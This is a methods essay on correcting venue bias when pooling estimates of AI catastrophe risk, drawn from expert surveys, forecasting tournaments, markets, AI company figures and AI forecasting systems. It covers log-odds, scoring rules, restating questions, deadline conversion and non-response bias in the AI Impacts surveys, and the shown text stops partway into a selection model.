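# Correcting for venue bias when combining estimates of AI catastrophe risk

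## The venues that produce AI risk estimates and the terms needed to compare them

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe come from surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, public statements by people who build AI and, since 2026, AI systems that make forecasts. These estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2026, opens with two of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had given 25%, while the institute's panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI in which at least 10% of the people alive die within five years, though the wording varies slightly between studies.

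The midpoint of 25% and 2% is 13.5%, but it is hard to say what that would be the probability of. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said that things might go "really, really badly", without specifying a deadline or death toll. The panel answered a question that specified both. Even if the wording had matched, nobody should expect the errors to cancel, because one man answering an interviewer on a stage and a few hundred people filling in a survey reach their numbers in very different ways.

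In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Michael Dickens (2025) wrote that on most subjects he simply believes the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, but that he found no forecast of risks to human survival he could trust in the same way. One Metaculus question gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while another set of questions implied a 3.66% or 12.16% chance of the population falling by more than 95%, depending on how the platform combined its users' forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and 10% for the same outcome arising from a failure to control AI. The second event looks like a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Dickens ended up trusting his own figure for AI, 50% by 2100, which he called poorly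 thought out.

A commenter, skmmcj, answered part of the complaint by pointing out that extinction and a 95% decline are different questions. The decline would leave about 400 million people alive, and a forecaster may well think that most such disasters stop short of killing everyone. The survey answers are harder to defend against the complaint.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecast is reliable only to the extent that the event resembles past cases, and that AI extinction has no past cases. One could therefore discard the estimates, but the essay also treats reliability as a matter of degree, so one can still ask how far off each source of estimates is likely to be, and in which direction.

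### Who answers, and for what reward

A venue, here, is a way of collecting probability estimates. Five of them supply nearly all the figures in circulation.

In an expert survey, recognized members of a field, often researchers who have published on AI, answer a questionnaire. They gain nothing from being accurate. The questions about catastrophe cover decades, so the answers can't be scored soon enough to matter to the respondents.

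Forecasting tournaments rank people by accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The best are called superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the term for people who placed in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Some studies, including this one, put superforecasters and experts on one panel. Superforecasters' reputation rests on short-run questions, even when they make forecasts about 2050.

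Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay if an event happens, so they earn money by being right. Alexander (2026) describes these markets as a multi-billion-dollar industry by mid-2026 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Platforms such as Metaculus award points instead. In both cases, someone has to determine whether the event happened. Markets can therefore cover only events that people can observe, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

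People at AI laboratories also give estimates in interviews and posts, where they choose the wording and nobody scores their forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) lists attention and reputation among the ordinary purposes of a forecast. An employer's interests may matter too. When Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, many readers saw the post as a blunder or as fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios added that prominent figures in AI had been voicing the same worry for years.

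The newest venue is the AI forecasting system, usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through a long search for evidence before it answers. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) puts catastrophe questions to several such models every week. Models don't need to be paid, but their training may have rewarded some kinds of answer over others. Their forecasts on ordinary questions are easy to score, and Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on those questions. It is not yet known how quickly that skill declines on more unusual questions.

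Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to score in every venue. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but Harford observes that waiting is an unsatisfactory tactic when the event is the death of all humans. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, there would be survivors to score the forecasts, but a single outcome is little evidence of who forecast better. If 2050 passes without a catastrophe, someone who had said 2% gave that result a probability of 98%, and someone who had said 25% gave it 75%. The result would be only weak evidence for the first forecaster, and it would take a quarter of a century to obtain.

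### Probability, odds and log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing small risks. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | As a ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
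| 25% | 0.3333 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |

Log-odds reflect how much evidence it should take to move someone from one probability to another better than percentage points do. An increase from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it is 2.31 in log-odds, about as large as an increase from 25% to 77%. Amodei's 25% and the panel's 2% differ by 2.79 in log-odds, a factor of about 16 in the odds.

Log-odds also make bias easier to remove. Suppose one way of asking the question doubles everyone's odds, which adds 0.69 to their log-odds. Someone who would otherwise have said 1% then says about 2%, and someone who would have said 25% says 40%. Subtracting 0.69 from the log-odds corrects both answers, whereas subtracting a fixed number of percentage points can't correct both and can easily make the smaller estimates negative.

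A group's estimates can be summarized by the median, which is the middle answer, or the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The two differ when the answers are skewed. In the survey that puzzled Dickens, the question with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean and hardly affected the median. Both are valid summaries, but comparing one venue's mean with another's median can produce a threefold gap between two groups with identical beliefs.

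### Calibration and scoring rules

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes". Anna says 20% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". Ben says 60% on 20 questions, of which 12 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other 80, of which 8 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful.

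A scoring rule turns that difference into a number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Anna averages 0.16 and Ben 0.12. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the general formula:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency, as Anna does. Discrimination is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, which is 0.04 for Ben. (Some papers, including *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), call this resolution, but a resolved question is one whose outcome is known.) Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 80% and 20% where he says 60% and 10%. Her discrimination is therefore also 0.04, but miscalibration adds 0.016 to her score, which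 averages 0.136. Carla knows as much as Ben, but her probabilities are too high, and anyone who had the record of her forecasts and their outcomes could correct them.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to a 1950 proposal for a score that dishonest forecasters could not game. Someone who believes 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for saying 5%, 0.05 for saying zero and 0.0875 for saying 25%. Under the other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

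The choice of scoring rule matters a good deal for rare events. If a disaster happens, forecasters who gave it a 0.1% and a 1% chance get nearly identical Brier penalties (0.998 and 0.980) but clearly different logarithmic penalties (6.91 and 4.61). A good Brier record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, which is roughly the skill needed to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

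Neither rule holds for extinction. A forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives does best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. Dickens relays a report that some Metaculus users have joked about doing this.

### Three reasons why estimates differ

Forecasters have often answered different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Researchers tend to ask about existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as permanent disempowerment. That category includes futures where nobody dies but excludes a disaster that kills a billion people if the rest recover. Two people with identical views can therefore report very different numbers without either making a mistake.

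People also know different things, or weigh the same things differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will match human abilities and found that definitions account for only some of the disagreement. Colleagues with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Murphy and colleagues measured something like this within one venue. Across the questions on which their experts gave a range, 51% of the total variation was between people and 49% was each person's own uncertainty. Everyone answered the same questions in the same survey, so neither the wording nor the venue can explain that 51%. Some of it will be carelessness, but some is knowledge and judgement, which are the reason to ask more than one person.

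What remains is venue bias: the part of an estimate's error that comes from how somebody collected it, and that it shares with other estimates collected the same way. A forum user replying to Dickens gave an example, that people with an interest in existential risk are likelier to take part in forecasts about it. The temptation to answer zero on extinction questions is another, and it pushes the other way. As a rough model, once everyone has answered the same question,

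stated log-odds = the person's own judgement + venue bias + noise

where noise is the scatter peculiar to one person on one day. Averaging a thousand respondents from one venue wears the noise down to almost nothing and leaves the bias exactly where it was. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) reports the same from research on combining forecasts, where taking the mean reliably reduces noise but need not reduce bias. A larger survey is therefore no cure.

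Researchers can separate the parts of an error when they have outcomes to check against. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained on different scoring rules and splits each version's improvement into less bias, more information and less noise. One version gained the most from reduced bias, and a different one gained the most from better information.

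Corrections should remove only venue bias. Restating the question handles differences in wording, and differences in judgement belong in the final figure. Catastrophe questions have no outcomes to check estimates against, so an observer cannot tell judgement from bias. Laboratory staff may give high estimates because they have seen unreleased systems, or because people who already expected disaster were more eager to work on preventing it. Comparing venues does not settle this, because a gap of 2.79 in log-odds is consistent with a laboratory figure that is 2.79 too high, a panel figure that is 2.79 too low, or any split between them. Determining the absolute level requires an anchor, which is a fact or assumption from outside the comparison.

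### The order of the work

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing bias from forecasts before combining them, since a pooled number no longer shows what each forecast contributed. AI risk estimates also need work before the bias is removed and after the forecasts are combined.

1. Restate every estimate as an answer to one question, with one outcome and one deadline. Otherwise a difference of wording passes for bias at every later step.
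2. Assess each venue: who answers, who declines, and what an answer earns them.
3. Test the venues on resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, so this step leans on nearby subjects and on smaller harms, which Harford thinks might tell us something about the larger ones.
4. Correct each estimate in log-odds, and state the anchor.
5. Pool the corrected estimates with a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one.
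6. Report the result with its range and with the assumptions that move it most.

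## Restating every estimate as an answer to the same question

Restating an estimate starts with writing down five things about it:

1. the outcome: what has to happen, and to how many people
2. the cause: whether harm by people using AI counts, or only harm by AI systems acting on their own
3. the deadline
4. any condition that the forecasters had to take for granted, such as rapid progress or no regulation
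5. the statistic: a group's median, its mean or one person's view

Each estimate in the examples below is restated as the chance that an AI catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 or by 2100, with nothing else assumed. For a group, the estimate is the median answer.

### Outcome and cause

Published estimates cover outcomes ranging from expensive accidents to human extinction. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a low threshold for catastrophe when they asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that could kill millions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths,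 more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The target is the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, which is hundreds of times the study's death threshold. The financial threshold is also low, since a single hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) used two much higher thresholds, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years and a reduction to fewer than 5,000 survivors. The 2023 survey of AI researchers covered extinction or permanent disempowerment in one question and "extremely bad" long-run effects in another. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, added an assumption to the disempowerment question and put it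 to the audience of a talk at Harvard.

| Outcome | Source | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | Karger and colleagues | 2100 | 12% (AI experts), 2.13% (superforecasters) |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Karger and colleagues | 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2023 survey of AI researchers | None | 5% |
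| The same, if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Kestin and Soares | None | 50% before the talk, 70% after |
| An "extremely bad" effect on humanity | 2023 survey of AI researchers | "Long run" | 5% |
| Over 1 million deaths, over US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | IDM | Five years | 20% for the risk that Axios reported |
| Things go "really, really badly" | Axios | None | 25% (Amodei) |

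The 2022 tournament asked the same people about both AI catastrophe and AI extinction, so their answers can be used to convert an estimate of one into an estimate of the other. The AI experts' median estimates were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, a ratio of 0.25. The superforecasters' were 0.38% and 2.13%, a ratio of 0.18. The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel puts AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, which would correspond to an extinction risk of about 1% at either ratio.

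The ratio changes with the deadline, the hazard and the people asked. For 2030, the same superforecasters gave 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001% for AI extinction, a ratio of 0.01. For nuclear weapons by 2100, they gave 4% for a catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, a ratio of about 0.02. A ratio of medians is also slightly odd, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other.

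The institute later brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. Its research director, Ezra Karger, discussed the project in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. As a check, the organisers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period, and the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio of the first estimate to the second is about 0.8 for the worried group and 0.1 for the sceptics. Apparently the worried participants thought that a disaster on that scale would usually be final, while the sceptics thought that humanity would usually recover. Using one group's ratio to convert the other group's estimates can therefore give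 a result that is wrong by a factor of eight.

Converting an extinction estimate into a catastrophe estimate is riskier than the reverse. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. Dividing by the experts' ratio gives a 40–80% chance of catastrophe, and dividing by the superforecasters' gives 56–112%, though a probability can't exceed 100%. An extinction estimate safely gives only a lower bound for catastrophe. Nearly every route to extinction would first kill a tenth of humanity, so someone who puts extinction at 10% should put catastrophe at 10% or more for the same period.

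Estimates of existential catastrophe can't be turned into estimates of mass death without a further judgement about how an AI takeover would go. AI systems could disempower humanity by taking control of the world's resources while the economy grows and most people live on, perhaps because killing them would bring the AI systems no benefit. That would be an existential catastrophe without mass death. The 22 forecasters had a narrower definition: extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. This definition excluded a takeover that left the world rich and populous. The institute had wanted something broader, but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived.

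Differences in cause are even harder to convert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered a catastrophe from any source and one "directly caused by AI". If terrorists killed a billion people with a virus they had designed with an AI model's help, some forecasters would count that as directly caused by AI and others would blame the terrorists. For a separate question about the next 1,000 years, the 22 forecasters were explicitly told to include misuse. No formula converts one reading into the other, but when the same people gave both figures, the any-source figure is an upper limit on the AI figure.

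### Deadline

Deadlines do have a formula. Let h be the hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h is the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is

p(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

because avoiding it for T years means avoiding it in each of them. The expert panel's 2% by 2050 covers about 24 years, so h is 0.084% a year. Over the 74 years to 2100 that comes to 6.0%, close to the 5% that the panel gave for 2100. The small difference means that the panel expects somewhat less danger per year after 2050, about 0.062%.

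By contrast, the 2100 figure implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate depends heavily on how the risk is spread over time. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance within a decade means 1.05% a year, which accumulates to 54% by 2100. But Hubinger need not believe the hazard is constant. Someone may expect one dangerous period, when AI first outstrips human abilities, and think that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through. If all of the risk falls in the first decade, the figure for 2100 is still 10%. The two figures differ by 2.4 in log-odds, nearly as much as Amodei's estimate and the panel's. For 2050 the range is only 10–22%, which is a good reason to prefer 2050 as the target year when many of the estimates are short-range.

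We can check the formula against the extinction forecasts of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Their medians were 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. A constant hazard calculated from the 2050 figure gives 3.0% by 2100, which matches their median. Calculated from the 2030 figure, it gives 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of 15, presumably because the experts did not expect AI to be able to kill everyone by 2030.

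Over very long periods, the formula can give results that are too low or too high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the 22 forecasters also considered the next 1,000 years, with a broader set of outcomes that included AI halving the population and greatly reducing human wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30%, although a constant hazard based on their 0.1% by 2100 yields about 1%. The worried group gave 40%, while the formula yields 98% for them. The broader set of outcomes explains some of the gap for the sceptics, but it makes the worried group's shortfall even larger. Much of the disagreement between the groups was about when AI would become dangerous, but a constant hazard assumes that the risk is the same every year.

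Conversion is therefore reasonably safe when one period is no more than about three times as long as the other and the forecaster has no reason to expect the risk to be concentrated in part of it. Interpolating between two stated figures is safer than extrapolating from one. For example, the panel's 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 imply about 3.5% by 2075, and any sensible assumption about how the risk accumulates between the two dates gives a similar figure. An estimate with no deadline has no T, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

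### Conditions and summary statistics

Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience in March 2026, before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They took their question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate was 50% before the talk and 70% after it, compared with 5% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the original question.

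The added assumption ought to raise answers, because it removes the futures in which governments step in and prevent the disaster. To get back to an unconditional estimate, one needs two more numbers:

P(disaster) = P(unimpeded) × P(disaster if unimpeded) + P(impeded) × P(disaster if impeded)

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if development is unimpeded and 10% if it is not, and who thinks the two cases equally likely, has an unconditional estimate of 30%. That calculation requires all three numbers. Kestin and Soares collected only the first, the risk if development is unimpeded, so nobody can calculate an unconditional estimate for their audience.

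The Harvard survey can't show how much of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from the assumption, because no group there answered without the added sentence. The authors list the assumption among several possible causes, along with the self-selected audience, the two years of AI progress since the earlier survey and the answer format. The researchers had typed in a number, whereas the audience chose among seven ranges, five of them above 20%. The lowest range was "under 5%", so an estimate of 0.01% was averaged in as 2.5%.

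The 2022 tournament offers cleaner evidence that conditions matter, because the same people forecast the same outcome with and without an assumption. Its superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 when they had to assume that AI would reach roughly human-level ability by 2070. A conditional answer should be pooled with unconditional ones only if the forecaster also states how likely the assumption is, so that the answer can be reweighted first.

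The Harvard gap also shrinks from tenfold to threefold when means are compared instead of medians. The audience's mean before the talk was 50.5%, almost the same as its median, while the researchers' mean was 16.2%. When a source publishes only a mean, you usually can't work out the median without the individual answers, and it is better to ask for those than to guess.

### A question that respondents probably misread

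Sometimes the published description of a question is wrong. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) predicted what percentage of the panel's members would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cancer treatments. The average prediction was 23%, which the Institute reported in 2025 as the average expert's probability that the world would most closely match the scenario by 2030.

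Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the forum writer titotal showed why the difference matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that the panel would mistake slower progress for it 20% of the time. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The expected share of votes is a third quantity, and the best answer depends on the scoring. In titotal's example, the best answer is about 35% if the penalty is the squared error and about 20% if it is the absolute error. Few respondents are likely to work this out during a long survey.

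The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that nobody can score "progress was rapid" objectively, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes in 2030. Karger added that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that person expects of the others, and that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal conceded the last point, but replied that a single answer can't separate a person's own opinion from their expectations of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to notice it, or may think that panelists answer at random.

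The institute's reasons justify asking a question it can score, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others did too, so the 23% can't be converted into the probability one would need to reweight catastrophe forecasts by scenario. titotal proposed asking for the plain probability first, then adding questions about the panel that can be scored.

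### Percentages or odds

Even when people understand a question well, they can give very different answers depending on the format they have to use. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'.

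In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw about ten events with known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%, a drop of 13.3 in log-odds, which is nearly five times the gap between Amodei and the panel.

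The organisers changed both the answer format and the list of examples, though people often describe the result as the effect of asking for odds instead of percentages. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the least likely examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. People can use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

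People can also misread the "1-in-X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that they may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number, and suggests giving the same figure in more than one format. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute noted that researchers have long known that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable, and that people often treat very small chances as zero. The public's answers in the experiment probably contain little information in either format.

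Whether the same is true of experts matters much more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee writing in a personal capacity guessed that the tournament's participants were less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages. A commenter replied that an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still be large. Lowering experts' answers by only a factor of ten would still shift them by 2.3 in log-odds. By the time of the 2024 interview, Karger's team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. It had begun testing formats on risks with known frequencies, such as death by lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, but Karger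 did not know whether that would hold up.

Until someone runs the test on experts, no conversion between the two formats is defensible, and the best course is to record the format next to each estimate. Nearly every venue collects percentages or an equivalent, such as market prices in cents. If percentages inflate small risks, they may do so everywhere, and detecting the inflation would then require an anchor rather than a comparison between venues.

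### When to leave an estimate out

A workable rule is to exclude an estimate if two careful people, restating it separately, could get odds that differ by more than a factor of ten, or 2.3 in log-odds. Beyond that point, the choice of restatement affects the result about as much as the differences between venues that restating is supposed to reveal.

Amodei's 25% can't be pooled because it specifies neither an outcome nor a deadline. Hinton's 10–20% and the figure of up to 20% that Axios attributes to Elon Musk also lack a deadline. The MIT study's one in five has the wrong outcome, and the Harvard medians have the wrong condition. Hubinger's figure can't be pooled as a point estimate either, but it can serve as a lower bound, because extinction within a decade would also be a catastrophe by 2050. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is a borderline case. Anyone who keeps its 5% has to state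 how much of that risk falls before the deadline and how much involves mass death, and should also show the pooled figure without it.

Excluding estimates that can't be restated as answers to the same question lowers the pooled figure, whether or not those estimates are right. Most of them are high, because people who speak loosely about AI catastrophe in public tend to be worried about it. Whoever pools the estimates should therefore settle the exclusion rule before looking at which numbers it removes, and publish the excluded estimates with the reason for each.

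## Adjusting expert surveys for who answers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its surveys produced the best-known expert estimate of existential risk from AI, a median of 5%. In the 2023 round, 85% of the researchers it contacted did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones, 5% is too high even as a summary of what AI researchers think.

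### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used a sampling frame (the list of people a survey tries to reach) of everyone who had published in the previous year at one of five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the counts. The team found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of the list, but 1,607 of those addresses did not work. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, which is 15% of those with a working address and about 13% of the original list.

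Before the main survey, the team ran a four-day pilot in which it offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

Respondents saw different versions of some questions, assigned at random. Four of the questions concerned outcomes on the scale of extinction.

| Question in the 2023 round | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
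| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the second question, but within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Assuming a constant hazard, the 5% in the 100-year version is equivalent to 3.9% by 2100 and 1.4% by 2050. These figures are still for extinction or disempowerment.

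The earlier rounds were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, and drew on two conferences instead of six outlets. Their medians were also 5% or 10%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth round, which dates from 2024. The newest figures are the best ones to pool, but the 2023 round is better for studying who answers, because Grace has published a long defence of it.

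### Other lists of experts

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, think about human extinction as part of their work, while a researcher can publish at a leading conference without having thought about it. In a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees, the median estimate for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. That median is 1.85 higher in log-odds than the AI Impacts figure, even though the deadline is earlier.

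The surveys were taken more than two years apart, and AI progress in that time may account for part of the gap. But, as a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted, AI safety leaders are selected for high concern. People enter the field because they are worried, and the organisers then invite the most committed of them. A perfect response rate would not remove this bias, because the result would still describe the kind of people who go to such summits.

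An older comparison points the same way. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covers 44 people working on long-term AI risk, observed that three earlier surveys had produced notably lower estimates on roughly similar questions. All four surveys were anonymous, so reluctance to be quoted can't explain the difference.

Large surveys of ordinary researchers can also leave opposite impressions. A team at University College London questioned over 4,000 of them, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they mostly aren't concerned about it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025, Grace puts the survey's response rate at 4% and says the team doesn't appear to have tried to measure or reduce non-response bias. The surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because someone can put the risk of extinction at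 5% and still care more about misinformation or inequality.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. Researchers may well have changed their minds, but a different sampling list or question wording could produce the same difference. Neither figure should be pooled with risk estimates, because neither is a probability of catastrophe.

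The mix of respondents' employers also matters. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories. A survey that draws its sample from published authors will miss laboratory staff whose employers keep their work private.

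Selection can happen more than once in a survey with several rounds. The study of 272 experts by MIT and the University of Queensland was a Delphi study, in which participants typically see the group's answers and then reconsider their own. Each round gives less interested participants another chance to drop out. Seeing the group's answers also makes people's errors more alike, so the 272 experts' answers provide less information than answers from 272 people who responded separately.

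Correcting for non-response can at best recover what everyone on a list believes. It can't show which list's members have the most accurate beliefs, although survey forecasts of AI progress that have since resolved give some indication. Anyone pooling the estimates has to choose a list first, and people who publish at the main conferences are a reasonable choice for "AI researchers".

### What the people who did not answer could believe

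Without any assumptions about the people who stayed silent, the survey results place very loose limits on what AI researchers think. Let r be the response rate and s the share of respondents whose answer is at or above some threshold. Those respondents are a share rs of the whole list. The silent share, 1 − r, might all be below the threshold or all above it, so the share of the whole list at or above the threshold lies between

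rs and rs + 1 − r

In the 2023 round, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad effects. With r = 0.15, the share of all contacted researchers who would have said so is between 8.7% and 93.7%. By comparison, the ordinary margin of error for about 2,700 respondents is two percentage points.

The gap between the limits is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, regardless of the number of respondents. A survey about AI safety arguments went to 1,090 AI professionals, most of them authors at a leading conference, and about 10% responded, so the gap is about 90 points. The gap for the University College London survey is 96 points. The limits can exclude one half only when more than half of the list responds, so a survey with a response rate below 50% cannot determine the median answer of everyone on its list without further assumptions.

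Grace applies the same worst-case reasoning to the narrower problem of people who started the survey but did not finish it, about 5% of respondents. Even if they were the least concerned 5%, the true median would be at the 47.5th percentile of the completed responses, where the answer is still 5%. The drop-outs therefore did not distort the result.

The reasoning also works fairly well for people who looked at the questions and left. According to Grace, they were only about 15% of those who looked. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the share at or above 5% among everyone who opened the survey would fall from 57.8% to 49%, and the median would be just below 5%. That is an extreme case, because many of them had probably left before the third page of questions, where extinction first comes up.

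Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from people who never opened the survey. If the 2,778 respondents were 85% of those who looked at it, about 15,000 of the 18,459 recipients (82%) never saw a question. They could change the result without differing much from the respondents. The median answer for the whole list would fall below 5% if fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have answered 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents.

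### A model of who answers

The worst-case limits treat every possibility alike, including the absurd one in which all 15,000 researchers who did not answer agree. A selection model gives a usable correction, but it requires an assumption about how researchers' opinions affect their willingness to answer.

Suppose that the log-odds x of everyone on the list follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance V, and that willingness to answer rises in proportion to the odds to the power k. Since the odds are e^x, willingness is proportional to e^(kx). The distribution of x among respondents is the original one multiplied by willingness:

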